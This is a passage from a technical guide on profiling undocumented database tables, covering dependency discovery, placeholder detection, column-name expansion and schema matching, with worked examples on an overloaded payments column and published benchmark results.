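An inclusion dependency, written A[X] ⊆ B[Y], holds if every value in column X of table A also occurs in column Y of table B. A foreign key normally requires this because, for example, a payment cannot belong to a branch that doesn't exist. The column it refers to must also be unique, so that each value identifies only one row. A program can therefore look for foreign keys by listing the inclusion dependencies whose target is a unique column or combination of columns.

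Functional dependencies can also help an agent find a table's grain. In a table of order lines, each order number determines one customer, but a customer can have many orders. *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for such dependencies with the TANE algorithm and gives the results to a language model, which can use them to decide whether a query needs to remove duplicates.

A regularity in the stored rows may be an accident rather than a rule the designer intended, however many rows follow it. If a small firm has one employee in each city, then city → employee holds until the firm hires a second person in one of those cities. One contrary row is enough to disprove a rule, so a single mistyped city can also hide a real dependency. Berti-Equille, Harmouch and colleagues (2018), in *Discovery of Genuine Functional Dependencies from Relational Data with Missing Values*, point out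 that the data being searched is rarely perfectly clean. When values are missing, the result can also depend on whether the program treats two blanks as equal.

REF is almost a key for the cheque payments, but the 6,000 payments have only 5,990 cheque numbers, so a few numbers repeat. A strict uniqueness test would reject REF, but a test that tolerated a few errors would accept it, and a join on REF could then count some payments twice.

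Inclusion dependencies give many more false leads, particularly with small integers. Suppose a support table rates each ticket's priority from 1 to 5, and the customers table numbers its rows from 1. Every priority is also a valid customer number, so the inclusion holds even though the columns are unrelated. This also happens between keys. If every table in a database numbers its rows from 1 without gaps, each table's key values all appear in the key of every larger table. With 71 tables, that makes at least 2,485 inclusions, whether or not the tables are related.

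*LLM-FK* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests narrow the search for foreign keys in AdventureWorks, a 71-table sample database from Microsoft. The database's 486 columns make 236,196 ordered pairs. The method kept only pairs with matching types and a valid inclusion, and used a model to choose the most plausible unique key in each target table. This left 2,034 candidates, including all 91 real foreign keys, or about 22 candidates for each real key.

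### Profiling one column in several parts

All of these measurements can mislead if a column has more than one meaning. An agent can check for this by profiling the column separately for each value of a possible discriminator, and again for each period. This is conditional profiling. The following query does it for REF:

```sql
SELECT TRN_CD,
       LENGTH(CAST(REF AS VARCHAR(20))) AS digits,
       COUNT(*) AS row_count,
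       COUNT(DISTINCT REF) AS distinct_values
FROM PAYHIST
GROUP BY TRN_CD, LENGTH(CAST(REF AS VARCHAR(20)));
```

| TRN_CD | digits | row_count | distinct_values |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 6,000 | 5,990 |
| B | 3 | 4,000 | 42 |

As a whole, REF looks like an untidy identifier with many repeats. When the agent separates the B and C rows, almost every C row has its own number, as expected for a document, while the B rows share 42 values, each used about 95 times on average. This is good evidence that REF has two meanings, although the agent doesn't yet know what either one is.

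The two sets of values do not overlap, since 5,990 and 42 add up to 6,032. A careless join therefore cannot match cheque 412 to branch 412 in the current rows. However, a profile describes only the data present when the agent takes it, and the join could make that error once somebody pays with a low-numbered cheque.

Splitting the column also reveals a link that an ordinary search would miss. If the company has a branches table with all 42 codes, only 40% of the rows in REF match it, so a program that requires most values to match will discard the pair, even though every B row matches. This link is a conditional inclusion dependency, which means that one column's values all appear in another, but only for rows where some other column has a given value.

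A conditional functional dependency works the same way. In a table of international addresses, the postcode may determine the street where the country is the United Kingdom but not across the whole table, because an American ZIP code usually covers many streets. Such a dependency can point to an overloaded field or, as here, to a field with one general purpose whose rules vary by country.

Dates can also be discriminators. The median of AMT is 118 before 2012 and 11,950 afterwards, about 101 times higher. Monthly medians would show whether the jump happened all at once. The agent should also compare the two periods within the C rows and within the B rows, since the overall median could also rise because one kind of payment is much larger and became more common. If the C and B medians both rise about a hundredfold in the same month, the obvious explanation is a change from dollars to cents.

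A switch from dollars to yen could also have produced a similar jump. In 2012 a dollar bought about 80 yen, so payments would have had to grow by about a quarter as well. That would be an odd coincidence, but the profile alone cannot rule it out. Independently kept totals for a month before and a month after the change would help more than another statistic.

Conditional profiling can produce false discoveries because an agent can try many splits. PAYHIST has six columns, so if each might determine how to read any of the others, there are 30 combinations to test. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, one or two would appear to matter even if all the columns were unrelated. A table with 40 columns has 1,560 combinations and would produce about 78 false discoveries. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 5% to about 0.003%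 for the 40-column table.

Small groups also produce false dependencies. Splitting 10,000 rows by 42 branches and 20 status codes would leave an average of 12 rows in each group. Many dependencies hold by chance in so few rows, and a group with one row satisfies all of them. An agent can reduce these errors by setting a minimum group size. It can also look for splits in half the data and check them in the other half.

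Statistical significance is also a poor guide in very large tables, where even trivial differences are significant. The size of the difference is more informative. A branch whose average payment is 2% higher than the others' probably records payments in the same unit, whereas the split in REF has no exceptions in 10,000 rows.

### Placeholders that look like data

Profiles often turn up sentinel values, as with the spike in birth years at 1900 in the Social Security sample. In 2006, Ronald Pearson described the wider problem as disguised missing data, meaning values entered in place of unknown facts. A well-known case is a set of Pima women's medical records that researchers use to test methods for predicting diabetes. According to the R Project's documentation, the data set was indexed as having no missing values, yet some of the women were recorded with a blood pressure or body mass index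 of 0.

Qahtan and colleagues manually checked 100 random tables from public sources and found placeholders for missing values in more than half of them. Some were obvious, such as a question mark for a person's type of employer. Others could pass as real data, such as 1 January 2001 in a file of drug side effects. Placeholders can also vary within one database. Abbott Analytics (2013) describes databases that used a different flag for each field, such as -99 in one and -9999 in another, and others that used -9999 and -9998 for two kinds of missing value. A value of -9999 could also be a real account balance.

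The FAHES program looks for placeholders by searching text for unusual patterns or repeated characters, as in the phone number 5555555555, and numbers for values far from the rest. An ordinary outlier test can miss a common placeholder, because hundreds of zeros make zero look normal. FAHES therefore removes every copy of the value it is testing and estimates how common nearby values are. In a column of blood pressures, for example, no values near 0 remain once the zeros are removed, so FAHES flags 0.

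The third method looks for ordinary values that serve as placeholders for missing data. Hua and Pei (2007) had studied this problem in data from sources such as web forms. Suppose a form preselects Albania as the customer's country. People who skip the question will appear to live there, but their ages, currencies and orders will resemble those of customers in general. FAHES compares the rows that contain a value with the whole table, and flags the value as a possible placeholder if those rows look like a random sample. The rows that contain a genuine value can also look like a random sample if the value has little to do with the other columns. Qahtan and colleagues consider detection "hard to impossible" when people leave a field blank because of what their answer would be, as when low earners don't report their pay.

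Qahtan and colleagues tested the program on 32 tables from five collections. It found between 73% and 98% of the placeholders, depending on the collection, but only 37% to 52% of the values it flagged were placeholders. For a general outlier detector, that share was at most 4%. They accept the false alarms because the lists are short enough for a person to check. An agent that automatically replaced every flagged value with NULL would be wrong about half the time or more.

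A detector can correctly flag a value without establishing what it means. In PAYHIST, 9999-12-31 accounts for 23% of END_DT and is thousands of years from any other date, so a detector would easily find it. But that date marks open items, and an agent that discarded the flagged rows as incomplete would lose all of them.

### Combining statistics with a language model

DBAutoDoc, the documentation system built by Nagarajan and Altman, combines profiling with a language model. It rejects possible primary keys that contain nulls or consist mostly of blanks or zeros, then scores the others:

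key score = 50 × uniqueness + 20 × name + 15 × data type + 15 × value pattern

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and a column normally needs 70 points to qualify as a key. A column of unique, sequential integers gets 80 points even if its name doesn't resemble a key, but the system then halves the score of any unique column with an atypical name, which reduces the 80 to 40. This is a serious weakness in databases with cryptic names, though the model can still propose the key later.

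The foreign-key score uses a similar formula, with a threshold of 60:

link score = 40 × value overlap + 20 × name similarity + 15 × repetition + 15 × target is a key + 10 × few nulls

The meaningless link between ticket priorities and customer numbers gets a high score of 80 here. With 1,000 tickets and no nulls, it receives full marks for everything except the name. The system has further filters for such cases, such as lowering the score when a column fits several tables or when the target table has far more rows.

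The model receives the statistics, up to ten sample values per column, and the descriptions of related tables. It describes each table and its columns, indicates its confidence, and suggests further foreign keys, which the system tests against the stored values. Information about one table can change the model's description of another. For example, if the order lines show that one order can have several deliveries, the model can revise its description of the orders table. The system repeats the process at least twice and stops when the descriptions are stable, usually after the second pass.

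Nagarajan and Altman removed the declared keys from AdventureWorks and tried to recover them. The statistics proposed 76 foreign keys, of which 15 were correct, while the model proposed 84, of which 75 were correct. The usual summary of such results is F1, which is twice the number of correct proposals divided by the sum of the proposals and the real keys. With 91 real keys, the counts give:

| Source of the foreign keys | Proposed | Correct | F1 |
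|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 76 | 15 | 18% |
| Model | 84 | 75 | 86% |
| Both, before filtering | 160 | 90 | 72% |
| Full system | 100 | 90 | 94% |

The model's own proposals score 86%, and the full system improves on them by about 8.5 points, which is worthwhile. The paper's ablation, which compares the system with and without some of its parts, reports a larger gain of 23 points from the filters because 71.7% is given as the score for the model alone. That figure is actually the score of the combined list, which includes the 61 false links from the statistics. The filters mostly remove errors that the statistics introduced.

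The contrast between 15 and 75 also makes the model look more independent of the column statistics than it was. The model saw those statistics when it made its proposals, so its 75 correct answers don't show what it could do from names alone. And when Nagarajan and Altman stopped the model from creating foreign keys, the system still found 49 correct ones, so the statistics could evidently be used to find more than the 15 credited to them in the first count.

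### The problem with a famous sample database

AdventureWorks has appeared in tutorials for years, so the model may have memorized some of the database's keys during training. Nagarajan and Altman acknowledge this and offer three replies.

The system also found primary keys for 97% and 93% of the tables in two private databases. But neither database had a list of correct keys to check against, so the accuracy of the 193 and 490 foreign keys it found was not measured. One of the databases also ran on Salesforce, a widely used commercial product whose naming conventions the model recognised.

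They also built a 20-table database with cryptic names that no model could have seen, and the system scored 97.6% on its primary keys. This is good evidence that memory doesn't fully explain the primary-key results. The test provides no such evidence for foreign keys, because the team had no answer key for them. The only measured foreign-key scores come from three public sample databases.

Their last argument, that the filters would add nothing if the model already knew the answers, doesn't follow, even apart from the error in the size of the gain. A model could recall 75 links from a tutorial, and the filters would still improve the result by removing false links that came from the statistics.

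*Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) compared models on a related task, filling in blank cells, and found that they did less well with private or specialised data. This suggests that they draw on what they have read online.

Tang and colleagues come closer to testing the point for foreign keys. They ran their system, which uses the DeepSeek-R1 model, on altered copies of several databases, always with the database's name hidden. MusicBrainz is a real music encyclopedia with 382 tables, and TPC-E is a standard benchmark about a brokerage firm. The figures are F1 scores:

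| Condition | AdventureWorks | MusicBrainz | TPC-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Tables emptied | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Names changed to Chinese pinyin abbreviations | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Names removed | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Removing the names cuts the AdventureWorks score almost in half. The model could have memorised the keys, but names also help a reader who has never seen the database. Abbreviating the names separates these explanations a little better, because it makes a remembered schema harder to recognise but preserves some of the meaning. The score then falls only to 0.83, so memory may account for part of the AdventureWorks result, but probably not most of it. Nagarajan and Altman's 94% is best treated as an upper estimate for an unfamiliar database, especially since they developed some of their rules on AdventureWorks itself. One rule favours the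 first column as the primary key, and every correct key in AdventureWorks starts with that column. On Northwind, another sample database, the system scored 75% for foreign keys.

### What profiles add to a model's reasoning

A result in the same table weakens the case for profiling. Emptying the database tables hardly lowered the scores, so the names and structure were usually enough to identify the foreign keys. The values mattered most when the names were missing. When Tang and colleagues also removed the system's instructions to consider names, statistics and meaning in turn, the AdventureWorks score without names fell from 0.53 to 0.28.

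In one reported case, a profile corrected a model's misreading of two linked columns in MusicBrainz. Both columns held the same kind of number, but the sample rows showed one in scientific notation because its first values were very large. The model treated those values as text and rejected the link. When it also had the data types and ranges, it correctly accepted the link.

Profiles also help with writing queries, though less than one might expect. The system in *ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) profiles each database once and reuses the result for every question. It sorts columns into measures, categories, identifiers, times and a few special types, and computes different statistics for each. It also looks for dates stored as text or whole numbers. If a column's name suggests a time, the system tries common date formats on a sample of the values and on the smallest and largest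 values, so that a few chance matches don't lead to a wrong classification.

Removing the profiles lowered ProSPy's execution accuracy on 110 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow from 54.5% to 48.1%, a difference of seven questions. Wang and colleagues gained 2.8 percentage points on the BIRD questions by giving their model fuller column descriptions, which included value ranges, patterns and dependencies. Both benchmarks come with documentation, so profiles might matter more for undocumented schemas. But ProSPy's best score on the full Spider 2.0-Snow benchmark was 60.5%, far below the leading scores, and today's strongest agents may already run many of the same checks themselves.

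These gains don't show that a standard profile will reveal an overloaded field. For a numeric column, ProSPy records the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation. The values in AMT are in dollars before 2012 and in cents afterwards. A single range for the whole column, for example, doesn't show that the unit changed, and the average, 9,495, is not typical of either period.

The key-finding systems assume that each column refers to only one thing. DBAutoDoc rejects a foreign key if fewer than 75% of the sampled values match, so it would probably reject the link from REF to the branches. The system of Tang and colleagues allows each column only one target, so if REF pointed to the cheques table in some rows and the branches table in others, the system would have to discard one of the two correct links. An agent using these tools on old business records needs to split suspicious columns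 first, then run the key search on each part.

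## Interpreting names and matching fields to a known system

A profile of PAYHIST can show that REF has two meanings, but not what they are. The names in a schema can often help, because whoever called a column POST_DT probably meant a posting date. But a name only records what somebody intended when they created the column, so an agent should treat it as evidence and check it against the stored values.

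### Expanding abbreviated names

Designers shorten names by cutting words short (CUR_BAL for "current balance"), using initials (FY_2021 for "fiscal year 2021"), leaving words out (Zip for "zip code") or changing the order (2018_BR for "birth rate 2018"). All of these lose information, so one abbreviation can have several plausible expansions. DT could be "date" or "data", and a lone E could be "employee" or "electronic".

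The rest of the schema often helps clarify a column name. A language model given only the name RUSS_CD may expand it to "Russian code", but if it is also given the table's name, RUSSELL_INDEX, it can recognise the Russell stock indexes. Neighbouring columns can help too. *ConStruM* (2026) gives the example of CHARTTIME, a column in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. CHARTTIME could hold the time of an observation or the time when someone entered it. The same table has a STORETIME column, which presumably holds the entry time, so CHARTTIME is more likely to be the time of the observation.

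A column's values can help clarify an ambiguous name. E_NAME might mean "employee name" or "employer name", but a column full of company names suggests the employer. In *NameGuess*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured how much values help, using 9,218 columns from the public records of San Francisco, Chicago and Los Angeles. GPT-4 recovered 69.3% of the full names exactly when given only the abbreviations, and 73.4% when also given sample values. People who saw ten values from each column recovered 43.4%.

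The low human score doesn't show how well people read their own databases, because the people in the test had never worked with the tables. In *Columbo*, Cai, Sheen and Doan (2025) also say that some of the abbreviations are unrealistic, such as "r" for "area". They found the scoring too strict as well, because it marked "geographical identifier" wrong if the answer key had "geography identifier".

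### Columbo

Cai, Sheen and Doan's own system, Columbo, reads only table and column names, because privacy rules often put the data out of reach. It works in three steps:

1. A language model sorts the tables into related groups, 30 at a time, and writes a short summary of each table and group.
2. For each table, the model receives up to ten column names along with the table's name and the summaries of related tables. It splits each name into parts, expands each part and joins the results. Nine rules tell it, for example, to leave numbers alone and add no extra words.
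3. The system looks for parts that it has expanded in more than one way, such as "dt" to both "date" and "data". It asks the model whether a single expansion should apply everywhere, and if so, corrects the others. It skips single letters, which often do have several meanings.

The team compared Columbo with the simpler NameGuess method, using GPT-4o for both. One of the five datasets was the city data from NameGuess. The others came from a finance company, a university system, a version of the AdventureWorks sample database, and EDI, an online repository of environmental research. To make the scoring fairer, the team listed synonyms for each dataset and accepted any answer that differed from the key only by a synonym. The figures are percentages of names expanded correctly:

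| Dataset | Columns | NameGuess, strict scoring | NameGuess, synonyms accepted | Columbo, synonyms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City data | 8,881 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 443 | 54.4 | 73.8 | 87.6 |
| University | 1,561 | 50.6 | 63.2 | 92.2 |
| AdventureWorks | 824 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 93.3 |
| EDI | 3,481 | 52.5 | 65.3 | 90.7 |

Columbo gained between 4 and 29 percentage points. Strict scoring had undercounted correct answers by 8 to 19 points and made the finance names look harder than the AdventureWorks names, when the finance names were slightly easier. But the new scores depend on which synonyms the team accepted. In the EDI data, for instance, "site" and "hub" count as the same word, which an outsider might dispute.

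The reasons for the gain varied by dataset. On the university data, Columbo's score fell from 92.2% to 69.3% when it had only the column names, so most of its advantage there came from information about the tables. On the EDI data, it still scored 87.1% without that information, but only 63.6% without the nine rules. Several of the rules concern the form of the answer, so part of the EDI gain probably came from stopping the model from adding words rather than from better understanding.

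The EDI staff have since used Columbo to help link 36,000 column names to a list of about 2,000 scientific concepts. Standard text matching on the abbreviated names was less than 30% accurate. After Columbo had expanded the names, a matcher based on machine learning reached 83%. Staff still confirm, reject or change each link.

### How names affect queries

Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*, studied what cryptic names do to the queries a model writes. They sorted names into three levels of what they call naturalness:

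| Level | Examples | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | service_name, ModelYear | Anyone who reads English |
| Low | AccountChk, RecvAsst | Most people, with a little thought |
| Least | COGM_Act, DfltSlp | Only someone with the documentation |

The study used nine real databases and 503 questions about them, with versions of each schema in which all the names had the same level of readability (Regular, Low or Least). The data and questions stayed the same, so any difference between versions came from the names. Changing the names to the Least level reduced the share of necessary tables and columns that models included in their queries by about 20% for every model tested. The difference between Regular and Low names was much smaller, so an owner who can rename only some columns should start with the least readable ones.

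Readable names did correlate with correct answers, but only modestly. Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation that runs from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.09 for Gemini 1.5 to 0.19 for two smaller models. These models are now old, and since the stronger ones depended less on good names, today's best models may depend on them even less. High scores on public benchmarks are weak evidence of this because, according to *SQLMorph* (2026), about 80% of the names in BIRD's development set are natural, while company databases often use their own abbreviations.

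Luoma and Kumar suggest giving the model a view, a stored query that presents a table under different column names, while existing programs continue to use the old ones. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) gives an example from a chemistry database where a column called "label" shows whether a molecule causes cancer. When a model was asked for carcinogenic compounds, it looked for the label "-". It correctly looked for "+" when the column was called "carcinogenic_flag".

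But whoever chose that new name already knew what the column meant. If an agent has to guess the meaning and gives the column the wrong name in a view, the guess will look like documentation to every later user. *EGREFINE* (2026) reduces this risk by running queries with each proposed name before accepting it, which worked significantly better than letting a language model choose. Even so, a name that helps a model answer the test questions can be wrong for some of the rows.

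### When a clear name misleads

If a company has reused a column, a clear name can do more harm than a cryptic one. Suppose the old FAX column now holds loyalty tiers. If it were named COL_17, an agent would have to examine the values to learn what they mean, but with the name FAX, the agent may assume they are fax numbers without checking. A quick check would reveal the mistake if the tiers are G, S and B, but if the column held ten-digit loyalty card numbers instead, the values would seem to confirm that they are fax numbers.

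The research on names doesn't measure this danger. Luoma and Kumar assume that names describe the contents, and both NameGuess and Columbo count an expansion as correct if it restores the phrase behind the abbreviation. A model that expands FAX_NO to "fax number" is scored as correct even if the column now holds something else.

There is also evidence that some models make little use of a column's values when they have its name. Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, tested how well models identify columns in business tables from customers of the software company SAP. When the column names were included, accuracy stayed almost the same even after the researchers removed every value. A model that works this way cannot detect that a column has been reused, which is one more reason to profile a column before interpreting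 its name.

### Matching against a documented schema

Names become more useful when an agent has a second schema whose fields are documented. Schema matching means finding the columns in two schemas that correspond in meaning. If PAYHIST's owner later bought a payments system with a published data dictionary, a good match between the two would carry the dictionary's definitions back to the old table. The usual procedure has five steps:

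1. Choose a reference schema. It might be an industry standard, a vendor's published schema or the system that replaced the old one.
2. List candidate pairs of columns.
3. Score each pair, using the names, the structure of the tables and the stored values.
4. Apply constraints, such as allowing each old column at most one counterpart.
5. Have a person review the result.

Even medium-sized schemas have too many possible column pairs to check by hand. Researchers often test matching programs by having them map MIMIC-III, a hospital database, to OMOP, a standard layout for health records. One version of this test has 268 MIMIC-III columns and 203 OMOP columns, which makes 54,404 possible pairs, of which 155 are correct. *SCHEMORA* (Gungor, Paulsen and Kang, 2025) cites reports that mapping one dataset to a standard like OMOP often takes 40 to 80 hours, even for experienced teams.

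A 2001 survey by Erhard Rahm and Philip Bernstein contains the best-known classification of matching methods. It separates methods that use only the schema from methods that also use the stored values. It also separates methods that consider one column at a time from those that consider how columns fit together in tables. A third distinction is between linguistic evidence, such as similar names, and constraints, such as data types and keys. A program can build several criteria into one method, or it can run separate methods and combine their scores, as COMA does. Researchers still use COMA, which dates from 2002, for comparison.

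### Similarity flooding

Similarity flooding, an algorithm that Melnik, Garcia-Molina and Rahm published in 2002, can use a schema's structure to choose between columns whose names match equally well. It assumes that if two columns match, their tables are more likely to match, and vice versa.

Suppose an undocumented table T1 has the columns AMT and DT. The reference schema has a PAYMENT table with "amount" and "date", and a STAFF table with "name" and "date". DT resembles both date columns equally, so its name can't show which one it matches. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

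1. It draws each schema as a graph, with a line from each table to each of its columns.
2. It makes a node for each pair of items that might match, such as T1 with PAYMENT or DT with PAYMENT.date, and connects each pair of tables to the pairs of columns inside them.
3. It gives each pair a starting score based on the names.
4. In each round, every pair adds a share of its neighbours' scores to its own. Here a pair of columns passes its whole score to its pair of tables, while a pair of tables divides its score equally among its four pairs of columns.
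5. It divides all the scores by the highest one, so that they stay between 0 and 1, and repeats from step 4 until they hardly change.

With invented starting scores, the first two rounds give:

| Pair | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and PAYMENT | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| T1 and STAFF | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| AMT and PAYMENT.amount | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DT and PAYMENT.date | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
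| DT and STAFF.date | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

In the first round, the similarity between AMT and "amount" raises the score for the pair T1 and PAYMENT. In the second, part of that score carries over to the pair DT and PAYMENT.date, which then ranks above DT and STAFF.date. All the scores fall, but only their order matters here.

The algorithm needs some good names to start from. *LLMATCH* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four easy tasks, each matching one table to another, and it scored between 0.59 and 0.89 out of 1. On the full task of matching MIMIC-III to OMOP, it scored 0.09 and COMA scored 0.04. The paper's own system, which uses a language model, reached 0.33 with the small model GPT-4o-mini.

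### Precision, recall and F1

The scores in that test are F1 scores, like the earlier ones for foreign keys. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the program finds.

precision = correct proposals ÷ all proposals

recall = correct proposals ÷ all true matches

For example, if a program proposes 200 matches for the hospital data and 100 of them are among the 155 true ones, its precision is 50%, its recall is 65% and its F1 is 2 × 100 ÷ (200 + 155), or 56%.

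Whether recall or precision matters more depends on who uses the matches. In *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models*, Buss, Safari and colleagues (2025) favour recall, because a person can usually reject a wrong match faster than find a missing one. That makes sense if people review the matches, and in *The Role of Schema Matching in Large Enterprises*, Smith, Mork and colleagues (2009) found that planners in large organisations often read a matcher's output directly. Precision matters more when an agent matches columns and then changes records without review, because nobody removes the wrong matches first.

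### Matching with language models

Language models can recognise that "ward" and "location" are related, even though the words are spelled too differently for an older program to match them. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, that researchers have tried asking a model directly, searching for candidates first, adding outside knowledge and letting agents plan the matching. They note that few agent systems for preparing data have been studied thoroughly.

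The simplest method is to put both schemas in the prompt and ask for the matches, but the amount of context affects the answers. *Schema Matching with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that comparing one column with all the columns of another table worked better than showing the model one pair of columns at a time or having it match two whole tables at once.

Schemora, a system built by Gungor and colleagues, narrows the candidate columns before a model ranks them. The model first writes several new names for each column. Some expand the original, so "loc_id" becomes "location identification". Others must avoid the original words, so "ward_id" becomes "location id", which may be closer to the reference schema's vocabulary. Schemora then searches the reference schema for names with similar words or meanings. The model picks the most relevant tables from the results and ranks their columns.

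The team measured hit rates, meaning how often the right column came first, or among the first three or five. They took the figures for the two earlier systems, Matchmaker and ReMatch, from the Matchmaker paper. In the last row, the model received the whole reference schema and no search results. The figures are percentages for MIMIC-III to OMOP:

| System | First | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
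| Schemora | 54.3 | 72.6 | 80.4 |
| Matchmaker | 62.2 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| ReMatch | 42.5 | 63.8 | 72.9 |
| Whole schema in the prompt | 23.5 | 45.1 | 62.1 |

The search and the new names both made a large difference. When the team stopped generating new names for the hospital columns, the right answer was among the first five only 42% of the time. But the team chose the best of 30 combinations of settings using the same data on which they report these results, which makes Schemora look somewhat better than it would on a new schema.

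Many of Schemora's wrong first choices had the right column name but the wrong table. For example, the hospital's admission number, HADM_ID, corresponds to "visit_occurrence_id" in OMOP, but several OMOP tables have a column with that name. Gungor and colleagues suspect that Matchmaker may have received credit for such answers, which would explain its lead on first choices, but they couldn't check because Matchmaker's code is not public.

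Hit rates also don't penalise a program for proposing a match for a column that has none. In the version of the test with 268 hospital columns and 155 true matches, at least 113 columns have no counterpart, so a score of 80% is possible only if the test leaves such columns out. This matters a great deal for an undocumented database, because a false match gives a column the wrong definition.

### Matching in both directions

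A model may also give different answers when the same columns appear in a different order. To address this, Buss and colleagues ask the model for matches three times, changing the order of the columns and sample values each time, and keep the matches that appear in a majority of the answers. They then swap the two schemas and repeat the process, which gives them a set of rankings for each direction.

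Stable matching is one way to combine the rankings. Suppose the model ranks "time observed" first and "time entered" second for both CHARTTIME and STORETIME. It also ranks CHARTTIME above STORETIME for "time observed". The algorithm then pairs CHARTTIME with "time observed" and STORETIME with "time entered". The result is stable because no column and field are each ranked above the other's current match.

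The team tested this with Llama 3.1, a model that an organisation can run on its own computers. Besides the hospital data, they used Synthea, a set of artificial patient records. The P, R and F1 columns are precision, recall and F1:

| Method | MIMIC-III: P | R | F1 | Synthea: P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA, using values | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| One direction | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
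| Both directions, stable matching | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Both directions, average score | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Stable matching made the proposals much more precise on both datasets, but it discarded many correct ones. This trade-off was worthwhile on the hospital data. On Synthea, stable matching lowered F1, and averaging the two scores worked best. Averaging might suit someone with time to review the proposals, while stable matching might suit an agent working alone.

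The F1 of 0.64 for MIMIC-III and the 0.33 from LLMATCH aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different. Buss and colleagues gave their program the two tables to compare, whereas LLMATCH had to find the right tables among the 39 in its version of OMOP. An agent with an unfamiliar database usually has to find the tables too, so the lower score comes from the more realistic test. Both systems used fairly small models that are no longer current.

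### Real company data

Bodensohn and colleagues studied how far results on public data carry over to company data. They had access to 100 widely used tables from an SAP customer, which is rare because such data is usually confidential. The typical table had 46 columns and about 473,000 rows, and 43% of the cells were empty. Many other cells held filler values such as 00000.

The task was column type annotation, in which a model chooses a meaning for each column from a fixed list. This is much like matching a table to a reference schema. The researchers compared the results with SportsTables, a public collection, and then made the business task more realistic in two stages. At first the models chose from about 200 meanings, then from all 5,089 that occur in the data. Finally, the researchers looked at columns that the customer had added to the standard product. The figures are F1 scores:

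| Model | SportsTables | SAP, about 200 meanings | SAP, all 5,089 | Customer's own columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The drop is partly due to the public test being too easy. Its correct answers are derived from the column names, so a model that can see the names has little to infer. Without the names, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.66 on SportsTables and 0.05 on the SAP tables, because a value such as F000 means almost nothing by itself.

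Some of the errors came from how the researchers prompted the models. GPT-4o's score on the SAP tables rose from 0.27 to 0.52 when it labelled one column at a time with the whole table in view, although this raised the cost from $4.37 to $53.85. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better, especially as agents that can run their own queries. But the meanings of the customer's own columns appear in no public document, so a model cannot have learned them in training. The agent has to find them in the company's records or ask someone there who knows.

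Bodensohn and colleagues were also surprised by how strongly the models' training influenced their answers, even when documentation and examples contradicted it. An agent matching an old table to a well-known product could therefore give a column its standard meaning even though the company had reused it for something else.

### Why a match is not a definition

Two columns can correspond without having the same meaning. AMT in PAYHIST corresponds to the "amount" column of almost any payments system, but copying its values without converting them would mix dollars with cents. Matched date columns might differ in time zone, and matched status columns might use the same numbers for different states. A match shows where to look for a definition, but the agent still has to check whether the definition fits the values.

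Buss and colleagues distinguish an alignment, a list of corresponding columns, from a mapping, a set of rules for producing the new rows from the old ones. Rules can convert values and include conditions. One of their rules copies clinical trials into a new table only if they took place after 1990, and joins the separate month, day and year into one date. Their methods for combining several answers work well for alignments, which are easy to split into pairs, but the researchers have no equally good way to combine whole rules.

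REF in PAYHIST needs rules with conditions. Suppose the reference schema has a payments table with separate columns for the cheque number and the branch code. The correct mapping is:

- if TRN_CD is C, then cheque_no = REF and branch_code is empty;
- if TRN_CD is B, then branch_code = REF and cheque_no is empty.

A matcher that allows each column only one counterpart will put 4,000 branch codes (40% of the rows) in the wrong column if it picks the cheque number, or 6,000 cheque numbers (60%) if it picks the branch code. Better names or a stronger model cannot help, because neither answer the matcher can give is correct.

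Allowing several counterparts does not solve the problem either. Schemora, for example, can match one column to a set of others, but it doesn't state when each match applies. A program that copied REF into both columns would put one right value and one wrong value in every row. The usual scoring would not notice, because it counts only the pairs of columns:

| Mapping of REF | F1 | Rows entirely correct |
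|---|---|---|
| To cheque_no only | 0.67 | 6,000 |
| To branch_code only | 0.67 | 4,000 |
| To both, without conditions | 1.00 | 0 |
| To both, with conditions | 1.00 | 10,000 |

An agent can still use an ordinary matcher if it divides the column first. After conditional profiling has shown that REF behaves differently for each value of TRN_CD, the agent can treat it as two temporary columns, one for the C rows and one for the B rows. Each then has a single correct counterpart, and the agent can write the mapping as a query:

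```sql
SELECT POST_DT,
       CASE WHEN TRN_CD = 'C' THEN REF END AS cheque_no,
       CASE WHEN TRN_CD = 'B' THEN REF END AS branch_code
FROM PAYHIST;
```

The query names both codes explicitly. A shorter version could treat every row that isn't a C as a branch payment, and it would give the same result today. But if the company later added a third code, such as one for card payments, the shorter version would treat the card references as branch codes. The longer version would leave both columns empty for those rows, so a count of payments with neither a cheque number nor a branch code would reveal the change.

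## Reading the programs and queries that use the data

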